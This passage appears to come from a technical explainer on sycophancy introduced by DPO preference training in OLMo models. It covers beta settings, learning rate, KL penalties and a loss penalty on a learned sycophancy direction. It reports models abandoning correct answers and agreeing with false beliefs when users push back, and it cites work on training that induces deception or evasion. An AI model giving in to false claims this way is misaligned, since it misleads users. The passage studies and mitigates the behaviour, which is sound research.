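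| Beta | Detailed answers | Agreement with false beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50.0% | 30.0% |
| 0.5 | 64.6% | 34.4% |
| 0.2 | 81.8% | 41.4% |
| 0.1 | 95.3% | 53.8% |
| 0.05 | 99.8% | 76.0% |

Raising beta from 0.05 to 0.1 reduces agreement by 22 points but detail by less than 5, because nearly all the answers are detailed at either setting. Raising it from 0.2 to 0.5 reduces agreement by only 7 points and detail by 17. A larger beta is therefore worthwhile only if the model has already learned the useful preference thoroughly.

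Few studies have directly measured how beta affects honesty, and Pollanen, who tested a range of betas, found no steady trend in Mistral's resistance to false statements. A larger beta also preserves the reference model's faults. The SFT version of OLMo 3 already abandoned about 12 per cent of its correct answers when challenged, so staying close to it would have limited the later increase but left that sycophancy in place.

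The evidence on weaker or shorter training is better. When Fel and colleagues lowered the learning rate for OLMo 3's DPO stage, sycophancy fell, but the model also fitted the preference data less well. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* reports that sycophancy increases with the amount of data much as preference learning does. For this dataset, no obvious stopping point gave most of the benefit with little of the sycophancy.

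Stopping early can help when longer training only does harm, as it did after the first epoch in Pipano and colleagues' summarisation experiment. Developers can also target a specific problem, for example by adding an SFT term or filtering by CHES score to limit displacement, or by correcting a reward that is known to favour agreement.

The strength of the KL penalty, which keeps the model close to the reference model, may matter more for online methods such as GRPO than for DPO. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) found that when a lie detector helps label the training data, DPO tends to keep deception fairly low, while GRPO's outcome depends more on the detector's accuracy and the strength of the KL penalty.

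### Penalising reliance on a sycophancy direction

OLMo 3's preference data is a hard case for the methods above, because nobody has managed to find the pairs that make the model sycophantic. Fel and colleagues left the data unchanged and added a penalty to the DPO loss:

L = L_DPO + λ · E[ ( (∇s(z) · v) × (z · v) )² ]

Here z is a hidden embedding from a middle layer, v is a unit vector representing sycophancy, and s is the preference margin, which measures how strongly the model favours the chosen answer over the rejected one. The embedding's component along v is z · v, and ∇s(z) · v measures how much the margin would change if the embedding moved slightly in that direction. Their product estimates how much the preference depends on sycophancy.

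If z · v is 2 and ∇s(z) · v is 0.5, the product is 1, and with λ = 0.3 the penalty is 0.3. If the margin stops depending on the direction, the penalty falls to zero even if the embedding still contains that direction. The model can therefore still represent sycophancy without using it to choose between answers. But the penalty is also zero if z · v is zero, so a low penalty does not prove that the embedding still represents sycophancy.

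To find v, the team used 4,706 conversations in which the SFT model answered a question correctly and a user then challenged it. They took the average embedding of the replies that gave in and subtracted the average for the replies that held firm. They recalculated this direction every 10 training steps because the embeddings were changing.

The penalty kept OLMo 3 7B's sycophancy close to the SFT level while preserving nearly all of DPO's gains on six ability benchmarks. Filtering the data, adjusting the reward and lowering the learning rate each lost more of those gains for the same reduction in sycophancy. The closest alternative, a form of steering during training that used the same direction, did moderately well.

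The penalty also worked on OLMo 2 13B and OLMo 3 32B, with values of λ between 0.1 and 1. The result for the 32B model is the least certain, because DPO had made it only slightly more sycophantic.

The change was concentrated in a small part of the network. Fel and colleagues took the ordinary DPO version of the 7B model and replaced five consecutive layers with those from the penalised model. The swap produced about three-quarters of the full reduction in sycophancy, and average benchmark accuracy stayed within 0.6 points of the ordinary DPO model's.

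Sycophancy remained detectable in the embeddings. The original direction's AUROC fell from 0.981 to 0.931 during training, but a refitted linear probe separated the test replies perfectly throughout. The test was easy because the researchers had written the replies from templates, such as "You're right, I apologize for the mistake" and "I stand by my answer", and the probe used the embeddings of those words. The result shows that the model still distinguishes giving in from holding firm, but not that a probe could predict which it will do before it replies.

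The method also has practical drawbacks. The developer needs examples of the unwanted behaviour to find its direction, and the penalty requires extra computation because training has to differentiate a gradient. The team found the direction using the same kind of multiple-choice conversation it used to measure sycophancy, so the benefit may not carry over to open-ended conversations.
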